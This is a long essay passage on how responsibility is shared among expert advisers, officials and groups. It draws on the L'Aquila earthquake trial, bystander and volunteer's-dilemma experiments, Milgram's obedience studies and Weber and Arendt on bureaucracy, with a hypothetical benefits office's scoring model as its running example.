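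Betz thinks experts can still avoid value judgments if they hedge. They can run the analysis under several assumptions and report the range of results, or say only that an outcome is possible. He points to guidance for report authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from processes scientists barely understand to those for which they can give a full probability distribution. Authors are supposed to make only the kind of statement their level of knowledge supports.

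In her 2009 book, Douglas replies that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough takes a moral judgment. Betz responds that experts can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic. "We do not know how the model treats people paid every four weeks" would have been that secure, and more useful to the manager than a good overall accuracy figure.

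It is hard to see how an expert could hedge everything. The analyst has left thousands of things untested and cannot list them all, so he has to decide which gaps might cause enough harm to mention. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, but says they should still aim for the ideal. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers cannot avoid value judgments, for fundamental practical reasons. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, proposes minimising the influence of values from outside science without trying to exclude it. That seems the most workable position for an office. The analyst should hand the manager whatever choices he can, including the cut-off, and disclose the important ones he had to make himself.

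### The L'Aquila trial

An Italian criminal case that lasted more than five years depended on what scientific advisers and officials each have to answer for. From October 2008, small tremors shook the area around the central city of L'Aquila, with more than 100 in March 2009 alone. An amateur seismologist, Giampaolo Giuliani, was using radon gas measurements to predict an earthquake, and many residents were frightened. On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks, but one of magnitude 4.1 struck that afternoon.

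*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) reconstructs what happened next from more than 1,100 pages of trial documents. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, phoned a regional councillor, Daniela Stati, to complain about the announcement. He told her he was sending the Major Risks Committee, a body of scientific advisers, to L'Aquila to calm people down, and that this was "more of a media move". He also told her the scientists would say that the tremors were normal and released energy, so the big earthquake would never come. "We will let the best scientists in the field of seismology talk," he said.

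The committee met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. The scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes, that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger, and that they had done little damage so far. Franco Barberi, the nominal chair, said that a big earthquake would come sooner or later, and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. The technical head of regional civil protection was in the room, but nobody asked him what emergency plans there were. People interviewed by Imperiale and Vanclay said there were none. Stati closed the meeting by thanking the scientists for statements that would let her reassure the public.

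A press conference followed, but the media broadcast an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had given earlier that day, before the committee met. He said there was no danger and that the scientific community had confirmed the situation was favourable, because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. He also said people would do better to drink a glass of wine than to worry. In Imperiale and Vanclay's account of the meeting, no scientist makes the claim about energy, which resembles what Bertolaso had said on the phone the day before.

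That night Barberi and another of the scientists, Mauro Dolce, each phoned Bertolaso to say the meeting had gone "as instructed". Imperiale and Vanclay think this suggests a political stunt. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 309 people.

Much of the meeting was about whether the tremors predicted an earthquake, but a resident deciding whether to spend the night outdoors needed to know whether her risk of dying indoors was high enough to justify leaving. Under the threshold formula, if she thinks dying in a collapsed building is 100,000 times as bad as a needless night in the car, she should go outside whenever her chance of dying that way is above about one in 100,000. "Unlikely" could easily mean a chance higher than that. The scientists' statement was defensible as seismology, but it did not justify telling people to relax.

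Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists. On 22 October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He found that their risk assessment was "too approximate, generic and ineffective" and had falsely reassured people. He did not convict them for failing to predict the earthquake. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, he thought them especially guilty because of their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation". On this view, the scientists were responsible for how officials used their meeting as well as for what they said in it.

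Nature News' *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* describes the defence's objections. The committee had published no minutes or statement before the earthquake, so a lawyer for one of the scientists asked how anything they said at the meeting could have caused the deaths. The case also relied mostly on relatives' memories of why the victims had acted as they did. According to Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake*, the prosecutor ended by calling De Bernardinis a "victim" of the seismologists. That description is hard to reconcile with the timing of De Bernardinis's interview.

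On 10 November 2014, an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It acquitted him over 16 deaths but not over 13 others (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, 2014). The judges called the reasoning behind the scientists' convictions "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, 2015). On 20 November 2015, Italy's supreme court upheld the six acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction (Cartlidge, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*).

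Only De Bernardinis, the official who had spoken to the public, was left criminally liable. A public prosecutor complained that the appeal ruling put all the blame on him and the civil protection service. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the outcome seemed appropriate because the scientists' analysis was technically correct. But she also said that seismologists need to take responsibility for how their information reaches people.

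Both of her points seem right. A criminal court has to connect a defendant's conduct to particular deaths, which is difficult when the public never heard his advice. The scientists could still have had a duty to speak up when Stati said she would use their statements to reassure people. Bertolaso, who had chosen reassurance as the aim before any scientist spoke, was not among the seven defendants.

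### When delegating to experts makes it clearer who answers

None of this shows that experts should have less power. Defenders of technocracy, the view that experts should have authority over some or all public decisions, can argue that the L'Aquila committee had too little independence from the officials who convened it, and that delegation sometimes makes it easier to see who is answerable.

Their best example is a central bank with a published inflation target. The government or legislature sets the target, and a small committee of named people chooses interest rates to meet it. Anyone can compare inflation with the target, and if the bank misses it, the legislature can summon the governor and ask why. The legislature may well be harder to hold to account for its own decisions, because hundreds of members vote on a budget with thousands of items, each can blame the others, and voters judge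 them all at once every few years.

This works best when the aim is easy to measure and publicly known. Even then, the target leaves some value judgments to the experts. An instruction to bring inflation down to 2% may not specify how many people should lose their jobs to get it there a year sooner. Raising interest rates too early does a different kind of harm from raising them too late, so the committee that sets them has to weigh the two errors, much as the benefits office does. Elected politicians remain answerable for the target, though they may find it convenient to let the bank take the blame.

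The minister could give the benefits office a mandate of this kind by publishing the sum she wants to save and a limit on mistakes, such as at most one wrongful stop in ten. If the model's scores are true probabilities, a cut-off of 90 would keep to that limit on average. She would have to defend both figures in parliament, and the office would have to count its wrongful stops to show it was meeting the limit.

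## Why an objection everyone could raise goes unraised

Any of the scientists at the L'Aquila meeting could have told the councillor that their findings were no reason for people to relax, and one of them would have been enough. Similarly, if several caseworkers at the benefits office notice that people with four-weekly wages keep losing their payments, only one of them has to tell the manager. Research on bystanders suggests that a problem is only sometimes more likely to be reported when more people know about it.

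### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané designed their 1968 experiment after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The New York Times had reported that 38 witnesses watched the attack and that none phoned the police. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it* that later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. However, the experiment does not depend on the story.

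The researchers recruited 72 students at New York University. Each sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had said he would not be listening. The other voices were recordings. In one, a student mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to choke and beg for help. The real student could not tell what the other listeners were doing, or whether one had already gone for help.

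| Other witnesses, as the student believed | Reported before the seizure ended | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

These percentages come from small groups of 13, 26 and 13 students. Everyone who believed they were the only witness eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who believed there were four other witnesses ever did. The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to help, rather than having decided against it. Personality tests did not predict who would help. Students who believed there were other witnesses said this had not affected them, so a caseworker who keeps quiet might sincerely deny that her colleagues influenced her.

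The victim, however, cares whether anyone comes. If each of n witnesses reports with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Using the percentages in the table, that gives 85% for one witness, 86% for two and 84% for five. By the end of the seizure, then, the extra witnesses had almost exactly offset each one's lower chance of reporting. But after 45 seconds, a single witness had about a 50% chance of having helped, and a group of five had none.

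Many later studies found that people are less likely to help when others are present, and *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed them. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) describes the effect as small to medium, and weaker when people thought the situation was dangerous. It also examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help the victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%.

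The footage does not contradict the seizure experiment, because Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person was less likely to help in a bigger crowd. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people did nothing even though somebody nearly always helped. The study is reassuring about attacks in public but less so about offices. A fight is easy to recognise and everyone can see whether anyone has stepped in, whereas nobody can see a badly chosen cut-off hurting people.

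### Other reasons for saying nothing

Silence in a group can have causes other than diffusion of responsibility. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) lists two that psychologists commonly give. One is pluralistic ignorance, in which people who are unsure whether anything is wrong look at one another, see nobody reacting, and conclude that all is well. The other is evaluation apprehension, or fear of embarrassment, in which a person may worry that others will think badly of her if she raises the alarm and turns out to be wrong.

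Pluralistic ignorance cannot explain the seizure results, since the students could not observe each other. Embarrassment probably played some part, because Darley and Latané thought the students feared making fools of themselves by overreacting.

All three could occur in a meeting where the analyst presents his model. A caseworker who suspects that 80 is too low might look round the table, see no one frowning and decide she has misunderstood (pluralistic ignorance). She might be fairly confident but afraid of asking the analyst a stupid question. Or she might be certain and unafraid, but feel no more responsible for objecting than anyone else.

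The best remedy depends on whether people stay quiet because of pluralistic ignorance, embarrassment or diffusion of responsibility. If a manager asked everyone to write down their view before the meeting, pluralistic ignorance would be much less of a problem, because people would find out that others had doubts too. A box for anonymous comments would reduce embarrassment, but it could make diffusion of responsibility worse, because nobody could find out who had known and kept quiet.

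### The volunteer's dilemma

A caseworker could also feel entirely responsible, know exactly what was wrong and still wait, hoping a colleague would object first. In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation as a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of N people decides, without consulting the others, whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone gets a benefit b, and each volunteer loses an amount c, which is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything. Everyone would rather volunteer than see the job left undone, but would most like someone else to do it. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, gives a panel of experts as an example. All the members want the panel to reach the right decision, but concentrating is tiring, and each can rely on a more hardworking colleague.

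If exactly one person volunteers to object, nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. A group of N people has N such equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, and people who cannot talk to each other have no obvious way of settling on one. An office can solve this by assigning a particular person to object.

Without any such arrangement, game theorists usually look for an equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike, and volunteers with the same probability p. People will only leave the choice to chance if both options are equally good for them. Volunteering always pays b − c. Holding back pays b if at least one of the other N − 1 people volunteers, so on average it pays b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]. Setting the two equal gives:

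(1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody volunteers is (1 − p)^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). Suppose the burden of objecting is a fifth of what a caseworker would gain from having the rule changed, so c/b is 0.2.

| People who could object | Chance that a given person objects | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |

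In this model, a person alone would always object, and each additional person makes complete silence more likely. By the first equation, each person in a group must face a 20% chance (c/b) that all the others stay silent, however many others there are. The chance of complete silence is that 20% multiplied by the person's own chance of staying silent, which rises from 20% in a pair to 92% in a group of twenty. The chance of complete silence therefore rises toward 20% as the group grows but never reaches it.

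Making it easier to object can therefore do more good than making the group smaller. Halving the burden of objecting would reduce the chance that nobody in a group of twenty objects from 18% to 9%, whereas cutting the group to five would only reduce it to 13%.

The game optimistically assumes that one objection is enough. Suppose instead that the manager acts on only one objection in four, regardless of who raises it or how many people do. The expected benefit of objecting then falls to a quarter, the ratio of cost to benefit rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance that all twenty people stay silent rises to 79%. If the manager acted on fewer than one in five, nobody would object, even if only one person knew about the problem. A manager who usually ignores objections may soon stop hearing any, and could easily mistake the silence for satisfaction.

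### What people do when they play it

Campos-Mercade tested the game with 80 people in Copenhagen. A "victim" started each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the losses. Each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had. The bystanders all knew exactly how much help the victim needed, which ruled out pluralistic ignorance and left no reason to fear overreacting.

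| Potential helpers | Helped at once | Never willing to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 98.2% |

Individuals behaved roughly as the model predicts. In larger groups they were somewhat less likely to help, but mainly they waited longer. Campos-Mercade takes this as evidence that they still cared about the victim and were hoping someone else would help. That seems right, because people who simply felt less responsible would have had no particular reason to wait.

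However, victims did better in larger groups, the opposite of the prediction. They were more likely to get help, and it came after an average of 3.2 seconds with four bystanders and 5.6 seconds with one, although the difference in timing was not statistically significant. The model treats everyone as alike, but about 30% of the bystanders never helped, whatever the group size. The chance that a victim is left with only such people is therefore 30% with one bystander, 9% with two and 0.8% with four.

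Other experiments also find more volunteers than the equilibrium predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play once, in groups of between 3 and about 100, where each member gained €10 if at least one volunteered. When volunteering cost €5, the predicted share of volunteers in the largest group was below 1%, but 21% volunteered. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, whereas only 67% of the groups of three did when volunteering cost €5, and 41% when it cost €8. The larger groups wasted money on unnecessary volunteers, with about 22 people in the group of 103 each paying €5 when one would have been enough.

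Some people may like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), every member of a group but one received $10, and anyone could give up a small sum so that the unlucky member got nearly as much. Between 15% and 36% of people, depending on the conditions, volunteered at the first possible moment. Others were willing to help only as a last resort. Guha instead proposes that some people always plan for the worst case, in which nobody else steps forward. Campos-Mercade doubts that eager helpers explain the Copenhagen results, because none of those bystanders chose to help immediately in every round.

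On this evidence, large groups should have little trouble producing an objection, but objecting at work can have far worse consequences than losing a few euros. When Bergstrom and colleagues raised the price of helping anonymously from $1 to $4, the proportion who refused even when nobody else could help rose from 21% to 40%. If objecting meant losing a promotion, that proportion might be 95%, and an office of twenty people would then have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing nobody willing to speak.

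### Waiting for the specialist

The people in these games mostly faced the same costs, but an analyst can explain what is wrong with a cut-off much more easily than a caseworker can. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, tested the effect of unequal costs with 252 students in Zurich. One student could steal 50 units from each of the others, and any victim could pay to get everybody's money back. In some groups the price was 25 units, whichever victim paid. In others it was 25 for one "strong" victim and 35 for any of the rest, and the instructions made this clear.

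When the costs were equal, each victim paid 47% of the time in groups of two and 24% in groups of five. When they were unequal, the strong victim paid 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five, and the others hardly ever paid. The strong victim's rate in groups of five rose to 84% by the last five rounds, apparently because people needed time to work out who should act. Groups with a strong member got their money back more often than groups of equals.

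Oddly, the kind of equilibrium that Diekmann used for equal players predicts that the weak member of a pair will act more often than the strong one. If both choose at random, each must act just often enough that the other does equally well by acting or not. The strong member therefore acts 30% of the time (1 − 35/50) and the weak one 50% (1 − 25/50). Real people more sensibly left it to the strong member, who gave up less by acting.

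In an office, that person is normally the specialist. When the manager announces that a score above 80 will stop payments, everyone can see that the analyst is the one who understands scores, so they wait for him to speak. But the technical effort may be only a small part of what makes objecting hard for him. His firm sells the model, his next contract may depend on the manager who bought it, and he might have to admit that he never made clear that the cut-off was provisional.

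Suppose that changing the rule is worth 50 to each person, and that objecting takes time worth 25 to the analyst and 35 to each of four caseworkers. If the analyst also expects to lose 30 in future work, his total loss from objecting would be 55, more than the change is worth to him, so he says nothing. The caseworkers know only about the 25, so they keep waiting for him to object. If they were playing the ordinary game without him, the chance that nobody objected would be 62% (0.7^(4/3)). Adding the analyst, who is better qualified to object, raises that chance to 100%.

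How often this happens is an open question. Przepiorka and Diekmann told people what everyone's costs were, so their experiment could not show what happens when part of the cost is hidden. An expert's silence probably does more damage than other people's, because the others may take it as evidence that nothing is wrong. This would be a form of pluralistic ignorance in which one person's reaction is especially influential.

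Whether people should wait for a specialist depends on what needs doing. Przepiorka and Diekmann describe an earlier field experiment in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Trained nurses were as likely to help when another person was present as when they were alone, but students were less likely to help when someone else was there. In the seizure experiment, all five women who believed that the other witness was a premedical student with experience in emergency wards still reported the seizure. Five people are too few to prove much, but Darley and Latané's explanation is plausible. Treating an injury may take training, but anybody can go and tell someone. Similarly, a caseworker does not need to know statistics to tell her manager about a pattern in the payments she has stopped.

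### When a second check helps

Organisations often respond to a mistake by adding another person to check. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that extra layers of safety can backfire, because guards may become less careful when they can rely on others. The same could happen to people who review a machine's output if they know a colleague will review it too.

Adding a second checker can reduce errors even if both checkers become less careful. Suppose one caseworker misses 10% of wrongful stops. Two equally careful caseworkers whose mistakes are independent would both miss a given wrongful stop only 1% of the time. If each relaxes because of the other, they are still better than one careful person as long as each misses fewer than about 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10. In general, N independent checkers are better than one if each misses less than m^(1/N), where m is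 the proportion that one person working alone would miss.

In the Copenhagen experiment, 25% of people would not help when they were alone, so groups of four would have done worse than individuals only if more than 71% of their members had refused. The actual figure was 35%. In the seizure experiment, 15% of lone witnesses had not reported the seizure by the time it ended, so the threshold for groups of five was 68%. The actual figure was 69%, so five witnesses were about as good as one. In the equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, groups always do worse than one person, because someone alone would always act.

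Making caseworkers independent may be harder than making them careful. Suppose that, of the 10% of wrongful stops one caseworker misses, eight percentage points would look correct to anyone reading the same screen. A second caseworker reading that screen could not get the figure below 8%, however careful she was. The cleaner's case was like this, since the wage records did show double her usual income for the month. A second caseworker would have helped much more by checking the payslips instead.

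## What people do when an authority takes responsibility

The caseworkers who wait for one another to object are equals, but most offices also have someone in charge, who can tell a hesitant caseworker that the matter is being dealt with and she should carry on. In 1961, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram began a series of experiments on how people respond to such instructions.

### Milgram's experiment

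Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes an early version of his obedience experiment. He recruited 40 men for what they thought was a study of memory. Each man met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and an accountant posing as a second volunteer. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the teacher to give him an electric shock after every wrong answer, going up by 15 volts each time. The machine had 30 switches, ending at 450 volts, but the learner received no shocks.

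At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four prompts to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". He was supposed to end the session if the fourth failed. Psychology students had predicted, on average, that about 1% of people would reach 450 volts, but 26 of the 40 men (65%) did, although many sweated, trembled and stuttered.

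When teachers worried about injuring the learner, the experimenter replied that the shocks might be painful but caused no permanent tissue damage. Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) quotes a salesman in a later version of the experiment who objected that nobody had the right to keep the learner there against his will. When the experimenter gave him the same reply, he said, "That isn't the answer," and soon refused to continue. He had noticed that the experimenter was giving a technical answer to a moral question. If a caseworker worried about stopping a cleaner's payments and her manager replied that the model was accurate, the manager would be giving the same kind of answer.

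### What changed when the arrangement changed

Milgram ran 23 versions in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten data sheets.

| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Another person presses the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
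| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| One of two experimenters takes the learner's place | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In the version of the experiment with the most obedience, the volunteer read out the words while somebody else gave the shocks. Most people in an organisation that does harm are in a similar position, since they contribute to it without carrying out the last step.

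When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, several teachers secretly disobeyed him, giving weaker shocks than he had asked for while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. A caseworker who distrusts a score might similarly work around it without telling the manager, whose records would then show everyone following the model without complaint.

In another version, two experimenters sat at the control desk. At 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out, one told the teacher to stop and the other told him to continue. According to Milgram, one of the 20 teachers had already stopped, 18 stopped at that moment, and the last gave one more shock. Nothing the learner did in any version had such an abrupt effect. Haslam and colleagues instead count 4 of the 20 as obedient, based on a second part of the session, because they consider the first part to have ended at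 150 volts. On either count, disagreement between authorities greatly reduced obedience.

It had this effect only when both experimenters seemed to be in charge. In the version where one of them lost a coin toss and took the learner's place, his demands to be let out worked no better than an ordinary learner's. Similarly, a statistician at a welfare charity may know as much as the analyst, but caseworkers may give her criticism little weight if it reaches them as a complaint from outside.

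Disagreement also might not help the cleaner. The teachers stopped, which was the safe outcome for the learner. But if two experts disagree about the scoring model and a caseworker responds by doing nothing, the result depends on the office's default. If the office stops payments first and reviews them later, the cleaner would still go without her money.

### Problems with the evidence

Tape recordings of the sessions show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts in the published procedure, according to Haslam and colleagues, who cite work by Stephen Gibson and Gina Perry. Some people who should have been counted as refusing may therefore have been counted as obedient.

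It is also unclear how many teachers believed the shocks were real. In a questionnaire about a year later, three-quarters said they had believed they were hurting the learner, and about a fifth reported serious doubts. Milgram found that in one version 58% of the believers had continued to the end, compared with 62.5% of all teachers, and concluded that disbelief made little difference. He added that some people may have claimed doubts afterward to make themselves look better. That is a reasonable point, but it also means the questionnaire cannot establish what they believed at the time.

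Disbelief is a bigger problem for comparisons between versions. Milgram's notes suggest people found some of them hard to take seriously, and he admitted that the staging was strained in one where the experimenter was called away. Many versions also had only 20 teachers. Large differences, such as 37 versus 9 out of 40, are probably real, but small ones may not be. Across the 21 versions that Haslam and colleagues could compare, 43.6% of people went to the end, so the famous 65% is not a general rate of obedience.

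### The agentic state

Milgram explained his results with what he called the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes. He still has a conscience, but he applies it to how well he is doing his job. He feels responsible to the authority but not for what it tells him to do. Milgram thought people learn this at home, at school and at work. Politeness, their promise to help and the embarrassment of defying someone to his face then make the agentic state hard to leave.

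A volunteer Milgram calls Mr. Gino took his orders by telephone and went up to 450 volts, although he thought the learner might be dead. He said afterwards that the experimenter's absence had made him feel responsible for the shocks, and that he would not have been nervous if the experimenter had been in the room.

Albert Bandura would call this displacement of responsibility. In his theory of moral disengagement, people usually avoid doing harm because they would reproach themselves for it, and displacement and diffusion are two ways they escape that self-reproach. The basic experiment mainly allows displacement, since the teacher can blame only the experimenter. When another person presses the switches, diffusion becomes possible too. Milgram thought people in that position feel doubly absolved, because an authority approved the act and someone else performed it. He also used diffusion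 to explain why so few teachers continued after two colleagues had refused. In his account, the three shared responsibility while they shared the work, and the remaining teacher bore all of it once the others had left.

Bandura's displacement of responsibility fits technical advice better than Milgram's agentic state does. The agentic state requires someone with a recognised right to give instructions, which an outside analyst may not have. A caseworker can displace responsibility onto anyone whose judgment she treats as decisive, including someone who only advised her.

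There is also evidence against the agentic state. After the experiment, teachers divided responsibility for the learner's suffering by percentage among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that those who had gone to the end assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves, while those who had refused assigned most of it to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's theory, reply that people may have blamed themselves afterwards without feeling responsible at the time. That is plausible, but if so, these answers cannot support the theory either.

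Another problem is that Milgram took the teachers' distress as a sign that they were only partly in the agentic state. If obedience is evidence that someone has entered the state, and distress is evidence that they have only partly entered it, the theory can fit almost any behaviour unless researchers can measure the state separately.

Grzyb and Dolinski ran a milder experiment in Poland, ending at 150 volts, to see whether people would obey less if they had more reason to feel responsible for the learner's mistakes. Of the volunteers who first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner the answers, 77.5% continued to the end, compared with 90% of those who only tested him. This difference could easily be due to chance. The volunteers who had taught him did need more prompting, but the researchers did not measure how responsible anyone felt, so the reason may have been that the volunteers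 had grown to like him.

### Commitment, trust and embarrassment

A rival explanation, called engaged followership, is that the teachers continued because they thought the research was worthwhile. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that people may do harm because they identify with an authority who presents the harm as virtuous. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*.) Milgram quotes one teacher, a social worker named Morris Braverman, who told the experimenter afterwards that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it".

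Responses to the four prompts give this account some support. The second prompt refers to what the experiment requires, while the fourth is a plain order. Grzyb and Dolinski say that the first three generally succeeded and the fourth always led to refusal, though the order should have worked best if the teachers had been mere instruments. They suggest that it failed because it contradicted an earlier assurance that people could leave. It may also have failed because the experimenter used it only after the other three had failed, so only the teachers most determined to stop heard it.

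They also cite a recent study in which people obeyed just as much when the researchers presented the experiment as a commercial marketing test. This is a serious problem for the idea that commitment to science explains the results. Their other objection, that the teachers were too distressed to be committed followers, is weaker, because people can believe in a cause and still hate what they have to do for it.

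When interviewers asked Milgram's volunteers why they had continued, few mentioned commitment. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz found that they tended to say they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher argue in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that these interviews confirm and extend their own account. Hollander and Turowetz reply to them in *Multiple compliant processes* (2018).

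If the teachers obeyed because they trusted the experimenter, they were much like Hardwig's layperson, who reasonably believes something on an expert's word. Mr. Gino said that the professor knew better than he did, and that if Yale thought the experiment was all right, so did he. He carried on even when he thought the learner might be dead, so he was deferring on more than the safety of the shocks. Even a well-founded belief that the shocks were safe would not have justified giving them to a man who was demanding to leave.

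The different explanations suggest different ways of getting a caseworker to stop following a bad score:

| Why she follows it | What would be most likely to stop her |
|---|---|
| She sees herself as the manager's instrument | Someone of equal rank to the manager tells her to stop |
| She believes in protecting public money | Evidence that the stops do not protect it |
| She trusts the analyst to have checked | Learning that nobody tested four-weekly wages |
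| She dreads a confrontation | A way to refuse without facing the manager |

The version with two experimenters does little to help choose between these explanations. It undermined the chain of command, but it also gave teachers a reason to doubt that the shocks were safe and let them stop with an experimenter's approval. The telephone version is more helpful. The experimenter knew just as much over the telephone, and the research was just as valuable, so trust and commitment alone cannot easily explain why so many more people disobeyed him, but embarrassment can. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison of Milgram's versions in which, on average, about 55% of people went to the end when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, and 11% when it did not.

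Several of these factors probably contributed, to different degrees in different people. An office that wanted to hear objections could reasonably start by making refusal less embarrassing, since it is easy to let caseworkers refuse in writing.

### Measuring the sense of agency under orders

People asked how responsible they felt may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, so psychologists also use an indirect measure called temporal binding. People tend to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it is, and many researchers treat this as a sign of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects.

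In 2016, Emilie Caspar and colleagues used this measure in an experiment where volunteers could harm one another, for instance with a real electric shock. Sometimes the volunteers chose freely and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. Each key press produced a tone, and the volunteers estimated the delay between the two. They judged the delay longer when following orders, which the researchers interpreted as a reduced sense of agency.

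*Only giving orders?* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, found this again and also tested the people giving the orders. If an order transferred the sense of agency to the person giving it, those in command should have perceived shorter delays when they gave orders than when they let the other person choose, but they did not. The person obeying seemed to lose some sense of agency, but the person in command did not seem to gain any. If this holds outside the laboratory, a manager who tells a caseworker to confirm a stop could reduce her sense of agency over it without increasing his own.

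Temporal binding is an indirect measure of responsibility. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, a 2021 paper by Caspar and colleagues, describes binding as linked to the sense of agency, and the sense of agency as tightly linked to responsibility, but either link might not hold. Some psychologists, including Marc Buehner, argue that binding comes from believing that one event caused another, whether or not anyone intended it. A person can also feel like the author of an action without feeling guilty about it, as most people do when they make tea.

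In the 2018 experiment, orders lengthened the perceived delay whether or not the key press led to a shock. The measure therefore seems to reflect whether people have a choice, with no sign that it reflects how they feel about doing harm. Because it compares averages across many trials, it could not show that a particular caseworker felt less responsible for a particular stop. It also has no bearing on whether she was less to blame.

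Caspar's volunteers were also following orders, whereas an expert often only gives advice. The results don't show whether people feel less like the author of a decision when they are free to reject the advice, or when it comes from a machine.

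## How organisations divide a decision among many people

Volunteers in Milgram's obedience experiments could see the man giving the orders, but a caseworker in a benefits office may never have met the analyst or the minister behind the rule she follows. Organisations divide work this way on purpose, because no one person could do all of it well. Sociologists and philosophers disagree about how this division affects responsibility.

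### Officials and their offices

In Max Weber's classic description of bureaucracy, each official has a fixed area of work, answers to the official above, follows written rules, keeps files, and gets the post through training rather than birth or friendship. The powers belong to the post, so a caseworker's replacement has the same powers over claims. This benefits claimants, who don't have to know or bribe anyone to get what the rules allow them.

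In his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation", Weber said that an official who thinks an order is wrong should object, but if his superior insists, he should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed. A political leader, by contrast, has to take personal responsibility for what he does and can't pass it to anyone else. This arrangement works only if somebody at the top has made the decision. The minister chose a sum of money and left the rest to others. If everyone below her obeys as Weber recommended, they all pass responsibility for the stopped payments up to a person who never considered them.

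In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and argued that it may be the most tyrannical kind of government, because people living under a tyrant at least know who should answer for what is happening to them. She still thought that people inside a bureaucracy could be guilty. Writing about the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, she pointed out that a court tries a person and not a system. If the defendant says he was only a cog, the court can ask why he became one and why he stayed. "Rule by Nobody" is therefore better understood to mean that it is hard to get anyone to answer for a decision, not that nobody is to blame.

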